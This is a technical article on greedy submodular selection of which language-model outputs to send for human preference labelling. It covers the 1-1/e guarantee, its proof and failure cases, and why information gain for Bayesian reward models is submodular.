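# Greedy selection of model outputs for human labelling: the 1 - 1/e guarantee and where it fails for learned reward models

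## The labelling problem and the concepts it needs

Greedy selection is a method for choosing which outputs of a language model human raters should judge when the budget covers only some of them. A developer starts with a large pool of candidate outputs and defines a score for how useful any set of labels would be. They then build a set one label at a time, always adding the label that raises the score most. The method comes from combinatorial optimisation. If an extra label never lowers the score, and the value of a label never rises as others are added, the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent, of the best score possible for a set of that size. Whether this guarantee helps in training language models depends on the score the developer picks and the kind of model the labels are meant to improve.

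### Why human labels are scarce

Developers use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. A label from a frontier AI model costs less than a cent. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, calculate a price of 1.30 to 1.55 dollars per human label by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill of at least 60,000 dollars by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it produced. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a lower range of 0.10 to 0.70 dollars for each pair of outputs.

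Labelling time is also limited. The Skywork project had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair and finished 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, a pool of 20,000 pairs would take them seven to ten weeks. Lambert explains that preference data works best when the outputs come from the current model or a closely related one, so developers can't easily stockpile labels. Buyers who need labels in mathematics or coding have to book raters weeks ahead.

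Banerjee and colleagues tested whether AI labels could replace human ones by training three open models on human or synthetic data at matched cost. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where they tried both. On helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result only when they spent 13,000 dollars on it, and then for only two of the three models. On summarisation it never did. Someone with a few hundred dollars should probably not buy human labels. Lambert still sees a case for them, because human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are less noisy but more systematically biased, and because companies at the frontier continue to treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of 1.30 dollars per label, a thousand dollars buys 769 human labels, so it matters a good deal which outputs are chosen for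 labelling.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Most of these labels are comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer. Developers then train a reward model to score outputs in a way that agrees with the raters' choices. They usually build it from a language model by adding a linear layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the reward.

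The link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. If outputs $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the probability that a rater prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{with the logistic function } \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95, so the model allows for raters who disagree or make mistakes. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ averaged over the comparisons.

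The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes no probability. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that no number of comparisons can therefore determine the absolute level of the rewards. Any sensible measure of the value of a set of comparisons must also concern differences between outputs.

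### Choosing k labels from a pool of n

Write $V$ for the pool, a finite set of $n$ outputs or pairs of outputs that could go to raters, and $k$ for the budget, the number of labels the developer can afford. An objective $F$ gives each set $S \subseteq V$ a score. The selection problem is to find

$$\max_{S \subseteq V,\ |S| \le k} F(S).$$

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, used realistic sizes. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten stored responses apiece, which allows 22,500 comparisons between responses to the same prompt, and sampled 20,000 of these as the pool. From that pool they chose between 125 and 1,000 for labelling, retrained the reward model, and began again. (An existing reward model stood in for the human raters, to keep the experiment affordable.) With $n = 20{,}000$ and $k = 500$ the number of possible sets is

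$$\binom{20{,}000}{500} \approx 5 \times 10^{1013}.$$

Checking them all is out of the question.

### Marginal gain, monotone and submodular

To illustrate the definitions, suppose half of a chatbot's traffic concerns coding, 30 per cent medicine and 20 per cent law. Let the toy objective $F(S)$ be the share of traffic whose topic has at least one labelled comparison in $S$.

The marginal gain of a label $e$ for a set $S$ is how much the objective rises when $e$ joins:

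$$F(e \mid S) = F(S \cup \{e\}) - F(S).$$

A medical comparison has a marginal gain of 0.3 if $S$ contains no medical comparison yet, and of 0 if it does.

An objective is monotone if no label has a negative marginal gain. The traffic objective is monotone because one more comparison cannot remove a topic the set already covers. If the developer subtracts the raters' fees from the score, the objective is no longer monotone, because a second medical comparison adds no coverage and its fee lowers the score.

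An objective is submodular if the marginal gain of a label never rises as the set it joins grows. In symbols, for all $A \subseteq B \subseteq V$ and every $e$ outside $B$,

$$F(e \mid A) \ge F(e \mid B).$$

The medical comparison satisfies this condition because its gain can fall from 0.3 to 0 but can never rise again. The condition fails for an objective that equals 1 when the set contains both of two particular labels and 0 otherwise, because adding either label gains 0 if the other is absent and 1 if it is present.

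Bach (2013), in *Learning with Submodular Functions*, starts from a different condition, $F(A) + F(B) \ge F(A \cup B) + F(A \cap B)$ for all sets $A$ and $B$, and proves it equivalent to diminishing gains. He also proves that it is enough to check that adding a single other label $j$ to $A$ never raises the gain of $e$, rather than comparing $A$ with every larger set. One set and two further labels are therefore enough to show that a function is not submodular.

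### The greedy algorithm

The procedure is short.

1. Start with the empty set, $S_0 = \emptyset$.
2. At step $i$, compute the marginal gain $F(e \mid S_{i-1})$ of every label $e$ still in the pool.
3. Add the label with the largest gain to form $S_i$, breaking ties in any way.
4. Stop at $S_k$.

For Shen and colleagues' pool and a budget of 500, this takes just under ten million evaluations of a marginal gain, which is feasible when each one takes little compute. *Sub-SA* (2024) applies the same loop to a related problem, choosing which examples people should annotate for use in a language model's prompt. The paper states the 63 per cent guarantee for any submodular objective, but the standard theorem also requires the objective to be monotone.

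People easily confuse the greedy algorithm with a simpler rule that scores each label on its own, by $F(\{e\})$, and takes the $k$ highest. On the traffic objective with a budget of two, the simpler rule picks two coding comparisons because each scores 0.5 alone, but together they still cover only half the traffic. The greedy algorithm also picks a coding comparison first, but every other coding comparison then has a gain of zero, so it picks a medical one next and covers 80 per cent of the traffic.

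The same problem arises with less artificial scores. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) selects training documents, without human labels, and represents each one by the direction in which it would move the model's parameters. Many of the highest-scoring documents can move the parameters in nearly the same direction, so selecting by rank uses the budget on redundant documents. The paper replaces the ranking with an objective that grows when the chosen documents span new directions.

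The two rules agree when $F(S)$ is modular, meaning that it is the sum of a fixed number for each label. The gain of a label is then the same whatever else is in the set, and taking the top $k$ is exactly optimal. Several popular scores are modular. Entropy sampling, one of the eight methods that Shen and colleagues compared, adds up how uncertain the current reward model is about the outcome of each comparison. The sum is largest when the predicted probabilities are near one half, even if the comparisons are near-copies of each other. The greedy guarantee holds trivially for this score, but the score has no term for redundancy, so a set that maximises it may still be a poor choice of labels.

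Shen and colleagues did not run the greedy loop for the scores that judge a set jointly, either. They gave each comparison in the pool a weight of 1, computed how fast the score changes with each weight, and kept the comparisons with the largest derivatives. This method is quick, but it ranks the comparisons only once, so two identical comparisons always tie and choosing one does not lower the value of the other.

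### Gaussian processes and what their variance ignores

Topic coverage is a crude measure of how useful labels are. A better measure would track how uncertain the predicted rewards remain, which requires a predictor that quantifies its own uncertainty. The clearest example is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a function's values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Here the function is the reward, and a covariance function specifies how strongly the rewards of any two outputs vary together before any labelling.

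Let $t$ be the quantity to predict, for instance the difference in reward between two outputs, and suppose each label is a real number equal to some reward difference plus independent Gaussian noise. After the labels in $S$ arrive, the uncertainty that remains about $t$ is the posterior variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(t \mid S) = \operatorname{Var}(t) - c_S^\top \,(K_S + N_S)^{-1}\, c_S .$$

The vector $c_S$ holds the prior covariance between $t$ and each noise-free label. The matrix $K_S$ holds the covariances among the noise-free labels, and the diagonal matrix $N_S$ holds each label's noise variance. When $S$ contains a single label, the subtracted term is the squared covariance between that label and $t$, divided by the label's variance including noise. So a label helps if it is strongly correlated with $t$ and not too noisy. With more labels, the inverse matrix accounts for overlap between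 them.

This formula does not contain the values of the labels, so a surprising answer leaves exactly the same variance as an expected one. A developer who knows the covariances and the noise levels can therefore choose the whole batch before collecting any labels, and waiting for answers would not help reduce this variance. The labels do affect the prediction. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean of $t$ is $c_S^\top (K_S + N_S)^{-1} y_S$, where $y_S$ is the vector of labels.

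Real comparisons don't have this convenience. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in a comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the rater prefers the first output. This factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.05 when $p$ is 0.95. Since $p$ depends on the rewards, which the labels are meant to reveal, the value of the next comparison changes as answers come in. One of the joint scores that Shen and colleagues compare omits this factor and uses only the differences between outputs. They note that this score would be the right one if labels were real numbers with Gaussian noise.

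A model of this kind suggests two natural objectives. Variance reduction is prior variance minus posterior variance, at one prediction or summed over several. Information gain is the mutual information between the labels and the model's parameters. Liu and colleagues list both posterior variance and expected information gain among the common scores for choosing comparisons. The two objectives behave very differently under the definition of submodularity, although they can look interchangeable.

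### Last-layer reward models and ensembles

A neural reward model is not a Gaussian process, but its rewards form one if only the final linear layer is learned and that layer's weights have a Gaussian prior. The rest of the network is frozen, so the reward is $r = \eta^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ is a fixed feature vector for each output and $\eta$ is the vector of unknown weights. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) suggests building $\phi$ by removing the last layer of a pre-trained language model. For a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters, that leaves 4,096 weights to learn. Shen and colleagues score comparisons as if the features were fixed, but then retrain the entire reward model after each batch, which changes the features.

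An ensemble is several reward models whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tried this early on with models that differed in the initialisation of their final layer. In *RewardUQ* (2026), the members are small networks that share one language model's representation of the text. The training loss includes regularisation terms because Bradley-Terry training would otherwise let each member's rewards drift by a different constant, which would inflate the disagreement. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses 100 members, samples sixteen responses to each prompt, and requests a label for the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across members.

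### Three responses and three possible labels

A very small pool is enough to work through all of this by hand. Take three responses to one prompt, with rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ that are independent and Gaussian, each with prior mean 0 and prior variance 1. Raters can supply three labels:

| Label | What the rater reports | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | $r_1 - r_2$ plus noise | 0.1 |
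| B | $r_2 - r_3$ plus noise | 0.1 |
| X | $r_1 - r_3$ plus noise | 6 |

The noise terms are independent of the rewards and of each other. Labels A and B are careful comparisons between neighbouring responses. Label X is a hurried direct comparison of the first response with the third, so its noise is much larger.

Each label here is a real number that says how much better one response is than another, with some error, whereas an actual rater would only choose the better response. With real-valued labels, the posterior is exactly Gaussian and the variance formula above is exact, so every calculation is too. With Bradley-Terry choices, the posterior would not be exactly Gaussian and the formula would only be an approximation.

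## The proof that greedy selection reaches 63 per cent of the best score

The 63 per cent guarantee holds for any objective that is monotone, submodular and equal to zero on the empty set, whether or not it involves a Gaussian model. Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved it in 1978. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) gives a compact version of the proof, and several later refinements reuse its central inequality.

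### The theorem and its proof

Let $S^*$ be a set of at most $k$ labels with the highest possible score, and let $S_i$ be the greedy set after $i$ steps. Assume the pool contains at least $k$ labels. (With fewer, the greedy algorithm takes everything, which is optimal for a monotone objective.) Then

$$F(S_k) \;\ge\; \left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right] F(S^*) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F(S^*).$$

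The proof compares two quantities at each step: how far the current set trails the best set, and how much the next greedy label adds. Suppose the algorithm has built $S_{i-1}$ and is about to choose its $i$-th label. Imagine adding the whole of $S^*$ to the current set. Because $F$ is monotone, the union scores at least as much as $S^*$ alone:

$$F(S^*) \le F(S_{i-1} \cup S^*).$$

Now add the missing members of $S^*$ one at a time, and call them $e_1, \dots, e_r$. The total rise in the score is the sum of their marginal gains, where each label joins a set that already contains $S_{i-1}$ and the labels before it. Because $F$ is submodular, none of these gains can exceed the gain the same label would have had if it had joined $S_{i-1}$ directly. So

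$$F(S_{i-1} \cup S^*) - F(S_{i-1}) \le \sum_{j=1}^{r} F(e_j \mid S_{i-1}).$$

All of these labels were available to the greedy algorithm at step $i$, and it took the label with the largest gain. Call that gain $g_i = F(S_i) - F(S_{i-1})$. No term in the sum exceeds $g_i$, there are at most $k$ terms, and $g_i$ is not negative (monotonicity again). Putting the pieces together,

$$F(S^*) - F(S_{i-1}) \le k\, g_i .$$

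The best set's lead over the current set is therefore at most $k$ times the next greedy gain, which means that each step closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. Write $\delta_i = F(S^*) - F(S_i)$ for the gap after $i$ steps. Then

$$\delta_i = \delta_{i-1} - g_i \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\delta_{i-1}, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \delta_k \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k} \delta_0 .$$

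Since $F(\emptyset) = 0$, the initial gap $\delta_0$ equals $F(S^*)$, and rearranging gives the theorem. The factor $1 - 1/e$ comes from the inequality $1 - x \le e^{-x}$ with $x = 1/k$.

| Budget $k$ | Largest share of the gap that can remain | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.00% | 75.00% |
| 3 | 29.63% | 70.37% |
| 10 | 34.87% | 65.13% |
| 500 | 36.75% | 63.25% |
| limit | 36.79% | 63.21% |

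The bound does not depend on the size of the pool, so a developer who picks 500 comparisons from 20,000 has the same guarantee as one who picks 500 from a million.

The recursion also holds when the greedy algorithm selects more labels than the comparison set contains. After $2k$ steps, the gap to the best score for $k$ labels is at most $e^{-2}$ of its initial size, so doubling the budget guarantees at least 86 per cent of that score. Greedy sets are nested, so the first 300 labels of a 500-label run are the greedy set for a budget of 300. If the money runs out early, the guarantee still holds for the labels already bought, provided the raters labelled the outputs in the order they were selected.

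### When a condition fails

Dutta and colleagues use a small example to show how greedy selection can fail without monotonicity. The pool has 101 labels, one "centre" and 100 "leaves", and the budget is 100. A set without the centre scores one point per leaf, and any set with the centre scores 1.01. This objective is submodular, but the greedy algorithm takes the centre first because 1.01 is more than 1. Every later gain is zero, so the score stays at 1.01, although the 100 leaves together would score 100. The first inequality in the proof fails here because adding the best set to the centre gives a score of 1.01, which is less than the best set's score of 100.

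So a developer who subtracts raters' fees from the score can't rely on the theorem. A randomised variant picks each output at random from the $k$ with the largest gains. On average, it reaches at least $1/e$ of the optimum, about 37 per cent, for any non-negative submodular score, even if the score isn't monotone.

Without submodularity, two labels can add more together than the sum of their separate gains, and the greedy algorithm can miss them. An example is the earlier objective that equals 1 when a set contains both of two particular labels and 0 otherwise. With a budget of two, every label has a first gain of zero, so the greedy algorithm picks its first label arbitrarily and will probably finish with a score of 0, although the two labels together would score 1. For milder failures of submodularity, a number called the submodularity ratio gives weaker guarantees.

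### Pools on which greedy selection does no better

Greedy selection does not always beat the bound by a wide margin. Suppose the budget is two outputs, and the objective counts how many of a chatbot's four known failures appear in the labelled outputs. Output P shows failures 1 and 2, output Q shows failures 3 and 4, and output G shows failures 1 and 3.

P and Q together cover all four failures. But every output initially has a gain of 2, so the greedy algorithm may break the tie by taking G. After that, P would add only failure 2 and Q would add only failure 4, so the final score is 3 out of 4, exactly the 75 per cent in the table.

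Greedy selection falls short of the best score even without the tie. If failures 1 and 3 have a weight of 1.01 and failures 2 and 4 have a weight of 0.99, G scores 2.02 and each of the others scores 2.00. The algorithm then has to take G, and the final score is 3.01 out of 4.

The same trap exists for every budget. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, describes a family of sets that extends the example. For a budget of three, there are 27 failures, each with a different three-digit code using the digits 0, 1 and 2. Three good outputs show the failures whose first digit is 0, 1 and 2 respectively, so together they cover all 27. One decoy shows the nine failures whose second digit is 0, and another shows the nine whose third digit is 0. All five outputs start with a gain of 9. If the algorithm breaks ties in favour of the decoys, it takes one decoy for 9 failures,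 the other for 6 new ones, and a good output for 4. It ends with 19 of 27, or 70.37 per cent.

In these pools, each greedy choice overlaps equally with all of the good outputs, so it provides part of each one's value but doesn't fully replace any.

### Why no efficient algorithm does better in general

Maximizing the number of covered failures is an instance of maximum coverage, the problem of choosing a fixed number of sets from a collection so that their union is as large as possible. Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for this problem can guarantee a share of the optimum that exceeds $1 - 1/e$ by any fixed margin.

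The proof starts with logical formulas made of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of its three conditions holds. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from those in which every assignment leaves at least some fixed fraction unsatisfied. Feige turns each formula into a coverage problem assembled from blocks like the 27-failure example. A satisfying assignment gives a choice of sets that cover every point without overlapping in any block. If the formula is far from satisfiable, most choices behave like the decoys, and the same number of sets can cover only slightly more than $1 - 1/e$ of the points. An algorithm with a better guarantee could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is NP-hard.

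An older result needs no assumption about P and NP. It treats the objective as a black box that returns $F(S)$ for any set the algorithm submits, and counts the submissions. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied a family of algorithms that try every possible starting set of $q$ labels and complete each one greedily. For a fixed budget this takes on the order of $n^{q+1}$ computations and guarantees a share of

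$$1 - \frac{k-q}{k}\left(\frac{k-q-1}{k-q}\right)^{k-q}.$$

They proved that no algorithm limited to that order of computation has a better guarantee. With $q = 0$ the formula gives the ordinary greedy bound. For a budget of 500, trying every possible first label raises the guarantee from 63.25 to 63.32 per cent. That gain is too small to justify the extra work, which is about 20,000 times as much with a pool of 20,000.

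These worst-case results rule out a better guarantee that holds for all monotone submodular objectives, but they don't determine how well an algorithm does on a particular pool.

### Why typical results beat the bound

In practice the greedy algorithm usually does much better than 63 per cent. Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2013), in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*, describe its results as often very close to the optimum. The oldest explanation is curvature, which Conforti and Cornuéjols introduced in 1984 to measure how far an objective is from modular:

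$$c = 1 - \min_{e:\,F(\{e\})>0} \frac{F(e \mid V \setminus \{e\})}{F(\{e\})}.$$

The fraction compares a label's gain when added to the rest of the pool with its value alone. If every label keeps its full value, the curvature $c$ is 0 and the objective is modular. If some label adds nothing to the rest of the pool, the curvature is 1. The greedy guarantee improves to $(1 - e^{-c})/c$, which is 79 per cent at $c = 0.5$ and 91 per cent at $c = 0.2$. Sviridenko and colleagues used more elaborate methods than greedy selection to raise the guarantee to $1 - c/e$, or 82 per cent at $c = 0.5$, up to an arbitrarily small error. They also proved that no algorithm with polynomially many evaluations can do better.

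Taking curvature into account improves the guarantee when labels overlap little. *Maximizing a Monotone Submodular Function with a Bounded Curvature* (2016) reports an earlier finding that curvature is close to zero when the objective is the entropy of the chosen points and the covariance function is a Gaussian radial basis function, which decays with distance. Curvature is probably higher for labelling pools. In the traffic objective, a second medical comparison adds nothing once the first is in the set, so the curvature is 1 if the pool contains at least two medical comparisons.

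Noise lessens this only slightly. For objectives of the form $\ln\det M$, where $M$ is the submatrix for the chosen labels, Sviridenko and colleagues bound the curvature by $1 - 1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the full matrix, provided the smallest is at least 1. Information gain for a Gaussian process has this form, apart from a factor of one half. A hundred copies of a single comparison whose noise variance equals its prior variance give $\lambda = 101$ and a bound of 0.990. The true curvature is 0.986, so the improved guarantee is barely above 63 per cent.

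Greedy selection can still do well when the curvature is high. If the score is the square root of the number of labels, every set of size $k$ scores the same, so greedy selection is optimal, yet the curvature is 0.996 for a pool of 20,000. *A New Approximation Guarantee for Monotone Submodular Function Maximization via Discrete Convexity* (2017) uses a function with curvature of this order to argue that curvature can't fully explain how well greedy selection performs.

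*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm* (Torrico, Singh and Pokutta, 2020) proposes sharpness instead. An objective is sharp if, for any set that differs a lot from the best one, adding the best set's missing members would still raise the score a lot. Sharpness has two parameters, $c \ge 1$ (unrelated to the curvature) and $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and the guarantee becomes $1 - (1 - \theta/c)^{1/\theta}$. This falls to $1 - 1/e$ as $c$ approaches 1 and $\theta$ approaches 0. With $c = 1$ and $\theta = 0.5$ it is 75 per cent. In the paper's experiments on film recommendation, non-parametric learning and clustering, sharpness explained the greedy algorithm's results better than curvature did.

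Torrico and colleagues' basic definition of sharpness measures how much a set differs from the best set by counting labels. This works poorly for a pool full of near-copies, because a developer can swap half of the best set for near-copies and lose almost none of its score. They therefore add a version that measures the shortfall in score. Both versions depend on the best set or its score, which the developer doesn't know, so sharpness can explain a good result but is hard to use to guarantee one in advance.

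### An upper bound for the pool at hand

A developer can get a better guarantee for a specific pool without explaining anything. The middle of the proof holds for any set $S$, greedy or not:

$$F(S^*) \le F(S) + \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest gains } F(e \mid S).$$

The right-hand side is easy to compute. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) traces the bound to Minoux in 1978 and notes that it can be much tighter in practice than the general ratio. Suppose 500 greedy labels score 90, and the 500 largest remaining gains add up to 5. Then no set of 500 labels scores more than 95, so the greedy set has at least 94.7 per cent of the best score.

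The bound on the best score holds at every stage of the run, so the smallest value it takes is also a valid bound. On the traffic objective with a budget of two and several comparisons for each topic, the greedy set covers 0.8. The bound is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 at the empty set, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1 after the coding comparison, and 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 at the end. The smallest value is 1.0, so the greedy set is guaranteed to reach at least 80 per cent of the best score. The greedy set is actually optimal here, but the bound overstates the best score because it counts duplicates as if each added its full gain.

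*A Primal-Dual Analysis of Monotone Submodular Maximization* (Chakrabarty and Cote, 2023) gives a selection algorithm that also produces a certificate of this kind. The algorithm has the same $1 - 1/e$ guarantee, and it returns an upper bound on the optimum that can certify a much higher share of the best score on a given instance.

### When the gains are only estimates

The proof assumes that the algorithm finds the label with the largest gain. Often it can only estimate gains, for example by averaging over simulated answers from raters. Suppose each chosen label has a true gain within $\varepsilon$ of the best available. The central inequality becomes $\delta_{i-1} \le k(g_i + \varepsilon)$, and the recursion becomes

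$$\delta_i \le \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right)\delta_{i-1} + \varepsilon .$$

Each step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and later steps shrink the earlier errors. Over $k$ steps the errors cost at most $k\varepsilon$ in total:

$$F(S_k) \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)F(S^*) - k\varepsilon .$$

*Submodular meets Structured* (2014) proves a more general version in which the error can vary from step to step, and the total loss is at most the sum of the errors. *Linear Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2024) sets a target for the total loss and meets it if each choice comes within the target divided by $k$ of the best available. If all $k$ choices meet this limit with high probability, the guarantee also holds with high probability.

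If every estimated gain is within $\eta$ of the truth, the chosen label's gain can be up to $2\eta$ below the best available, because the estimate may be $\eta$ too high for the chosen label and $\eta$ too low for the best one. In the run that scored 90 with 500 labels, the average gain was 0.18 per label. With estimates accurate to 0.005, the total loss would be at most 5 points, but with estimates accurate only to 0.1 it could reach 100 points, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

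Proportional errors weaken the guarantee less. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Influence Maximization* (2019) shows that if each chosen label has at least $1 - \varepsilon$ times the best available gain, the guarantee shrinks by no more than the same factor. For example, if every choice has at least 90 per cent of the best available gain, greedy selection still reaches at least 57 per cent of the optimum.

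Errors in $F$ itself are far more damaging than errors of the same relative size in the gains, because a gain is the difference between two scores that are nearly equal late in the run. At a score of 90, a 1 per cent error is 0.9, five times the average gain, so unless the errors in the two scores cancel, they are much larger than the gain being measured. *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions* (2024) shows that the greedy algorithm still reaches a constant share of the optimum when the relative error in $F$ is at most about $1/k$. If the error shrinks even slightly more slowly than $1/k$ as the budget grows, the algorithm fails to reach any constant share on some objectives, including some that are modular apart from the error. With 500 labels, the threshold is a relative error of about 0.2 per cent.

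### Faster versions and labels with different prices

Lazy greedy selection, which also goes back to Minoux, usually computes far fewer gains than the plain version, which computes almost ten million for a pool of 20,000 and a budget of 500. It keeps the labels in a queue, ordered by their most recently computed gains. At each step it recomputes the gain of the label at the front. If the new gain is at least as large as the next stored gain, the algorithm takes the label. Otherwise it puts the label back in the queue with its new gain and tries again.

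This works because submodularity makes an old gain an upper bound on the current one, so a label with a low stored gain can't have become the best choice. With the same tie-breaking rule, the lazy version returns the same set. Dutta and colleagues report that it is often orders of magnitude faster, although the worst case is no better. If the objective isn't submodular, a label's gain may have risen since it was last computed, and the lazy version can pass over that label.

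Stochastic greedy selection saves work by taking the best label from a random sample of those remaining at each step. A sample of $(n/k)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ labels is enough for an average score of at least $1 - 1/e - \varepsilon$ times the optimum. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the same pool, there are about 185 labels to check per step and about 92,000 gains to compute in total, less than a hundredth of the original number. The sample only has to include a member of the best set that hasn't been chosen yet often enough, since on average those members have gains large enough to close about $1/k$ of the gap.

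All of this assumes that labels cost the same, but the annotators in the Skywork project needed far longer for some pairs than for others. When costs differ, plain greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly, because one expensive label with a slightly larger gain may use up the whole budget. Labels can instead be ranked by gain per dollar, but Dutta and colleagues point out that this can also fail badly on its own. They add that choosing the higher-scoring of its result and the best single affordable label guarantees at least 32 per cent of the optimum. Running the gain-per-dollar method from every affordable starting set of up to three labels and keeping the best result restores the full $1 - 1/e$ guarantee, but the number of evaluations grows as $n^5$, which is impractical for 20,000 labels. An upper bound on the optimum for the specific pool is more useful here, because it limits how far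 a selection can be from the best score. *Data-dependent Evaluations for Budgeted Submodular Maximization* (Zhang, Tang and Tang, 2026) derives new bounds of this kind for budgets with unequal costs.

### What the percentage does not mean

The ratio compares the greedy set with the best set under the same objective, so a high ratio does not show that the greedy set is good if the objective is poor. For example, the ratio for entropy sampling is always 100 per cent, even when the chosen set is full of near-copies.

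The theorem also doesn't imply that greedy selection beats random selection. In the example with outputs P, Q and G, the three possible pairs cover 4, 3 and 3 failures. A random pair covers 3.33 on average, while the greedy algorithm covers 3 if it starts with G. With the adjusted weights it always starts with G, so random selection is better on average. Such pools are contrived, but the theorem doesn't exclude them.

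The condition $F(\emptyset) = 0$ matters because the proof bounds the rise in score above the empty set, while the ratio of total scores depends on where the scale starts. If a developer adds 100 points to every score in that example, the greedy set contains the same two outputs but has 103 points out of a possible 104, or 99 per cent. If they subtract 3 points instead, it has 0 out of 1.

For the same reason, a guarantee on the share of failures found does little to limit the number missed. If the best 500 labels would expose 99 of 100 failures, the theorem guarantees that the greedy set exposes at least 63, so it could miss 37 while the best set misses one.

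Rescaling can distort the ratio just as badly. Replacing $F$ with any strictly increasing function of it doesn't change which labels the greedy algorithm chooses, because the label with the largest gain is the one that makes the total score highest. But the percentage of the best score can change. Suppose the best set has an information gain of 10 nats and the greedy set has 6.32, the least the theorem allows. In a Gaussian model, the exponential of the information gain is the factor by which the labels shrink the volume of plausible parameter values. That factor is about 22,000 for the best set and 556 for the greedy set, so the greedy set has 63 per cent of the best information gain but only 2.5 per cent of the best shrinkage factor.

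The guarantee applies even less to reward-model accuracy, which isn't a fixed function of the information gain or of any other objective discussed so far. Nor does the theorem apply if $F(S)$ is defined as the improvement in accuracy after training on the labels in $S$. This objective is not monotone, because raters make mistakes and one wrong label can make a trained model less accurate.

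## Proofs that information gain is submodular

Information gain, unlike reward-model accuracy, meets every condition of the greedy theorem if the raters' answers are independent given the model's parameters. Krause and Guestrin (2005) proved this in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* for sensors that measure hidden quantities, such as the temperature in different parts of a building. The same proof works for raters in place of sensors, with the reward model's parameters as the hidden quantities.

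### The general proof

Let $\theta$ be all the parameters, $Y_e$ the answer that label $e$ will give, and $Y_S$ the answers that all the labels in $S$ will give. The entropy of an answer, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \ln p(y)$, measures how unpredictable it is. An answer known in advance has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin flip has an entropy of $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid Z)$ is the entropy of $Y$ that remains, on average, once $Z$ is known.

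The information gain of $S$ is the amount by which the answers reduce uncertainty about the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric, so it is also the amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the answers:

$$F(S) = H(Y_S) - H(Y_S \mid \theta).$$

Now assume that the answers are independent given $\theta$. Under the Bradley-Terry model this is natural, because fixed rewards turn each comparison into a separate flip of a biased coin. The entropies of independent answers add up, so

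$$F(S) = H(Y_S) - \sum_{e \in S} H(Y_e \mid \theta).$$

When label $e$ joins the set, the joint entropy rises by $H(Y_e \mid Y_S)$ and the sum gains one term. The marginal gain is therefore

$$F(e \mid S) = H(Y_e \mid Y_S) - H(Y_e \mid \theta).$$

The first term, $H(Y_e \mid Y_S)$, never rises as $S$ grows, because extra information cannot increase entropy on average. The second term, $H(Y_e \mid \theta)$, does not depend on $S$. The marginal gain therefore never rises as $S$ grows, so $F$ is submodular. The marginal gain is also never negative, because learning $\theta$ in addition to $Y_S$ cannot raise the entropy of $Y_e$ on average, and it brings that entropy to exactly $H(Y_e \mid \theta)$ since the labels are independent given $\theta$. These two properties, together with $F(\emptyset) = 0$, guarantee that greedy selection reaches at least 63 per cent of the best information gain available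 for the budget.

This proof allows any prior and lets the reward depend on the parameters in any way, so it covers Bayesian neural reward models (those with a probability distribution over their weights) as well as Gaussian processes. *BatchBALD* (2019) gives essentially the same proof for Bayesian neural networks.

A prior with only two possibilities is enough to show the gains falling. Suppose the first response in a comparison is either better by 3 or worse by 3, with equal probability. Before any labelling, the rater is equally likely to choose either response, so the entropy of the choice is 0.69 nats. If the developer knew the true difference, they could predict the choice 95 per cent of the time, and the entropy would be 0.19 nats. The first label therefore provides 0.50 nats of information. A second rater's label on the same comparison adds only 0.11 nats.

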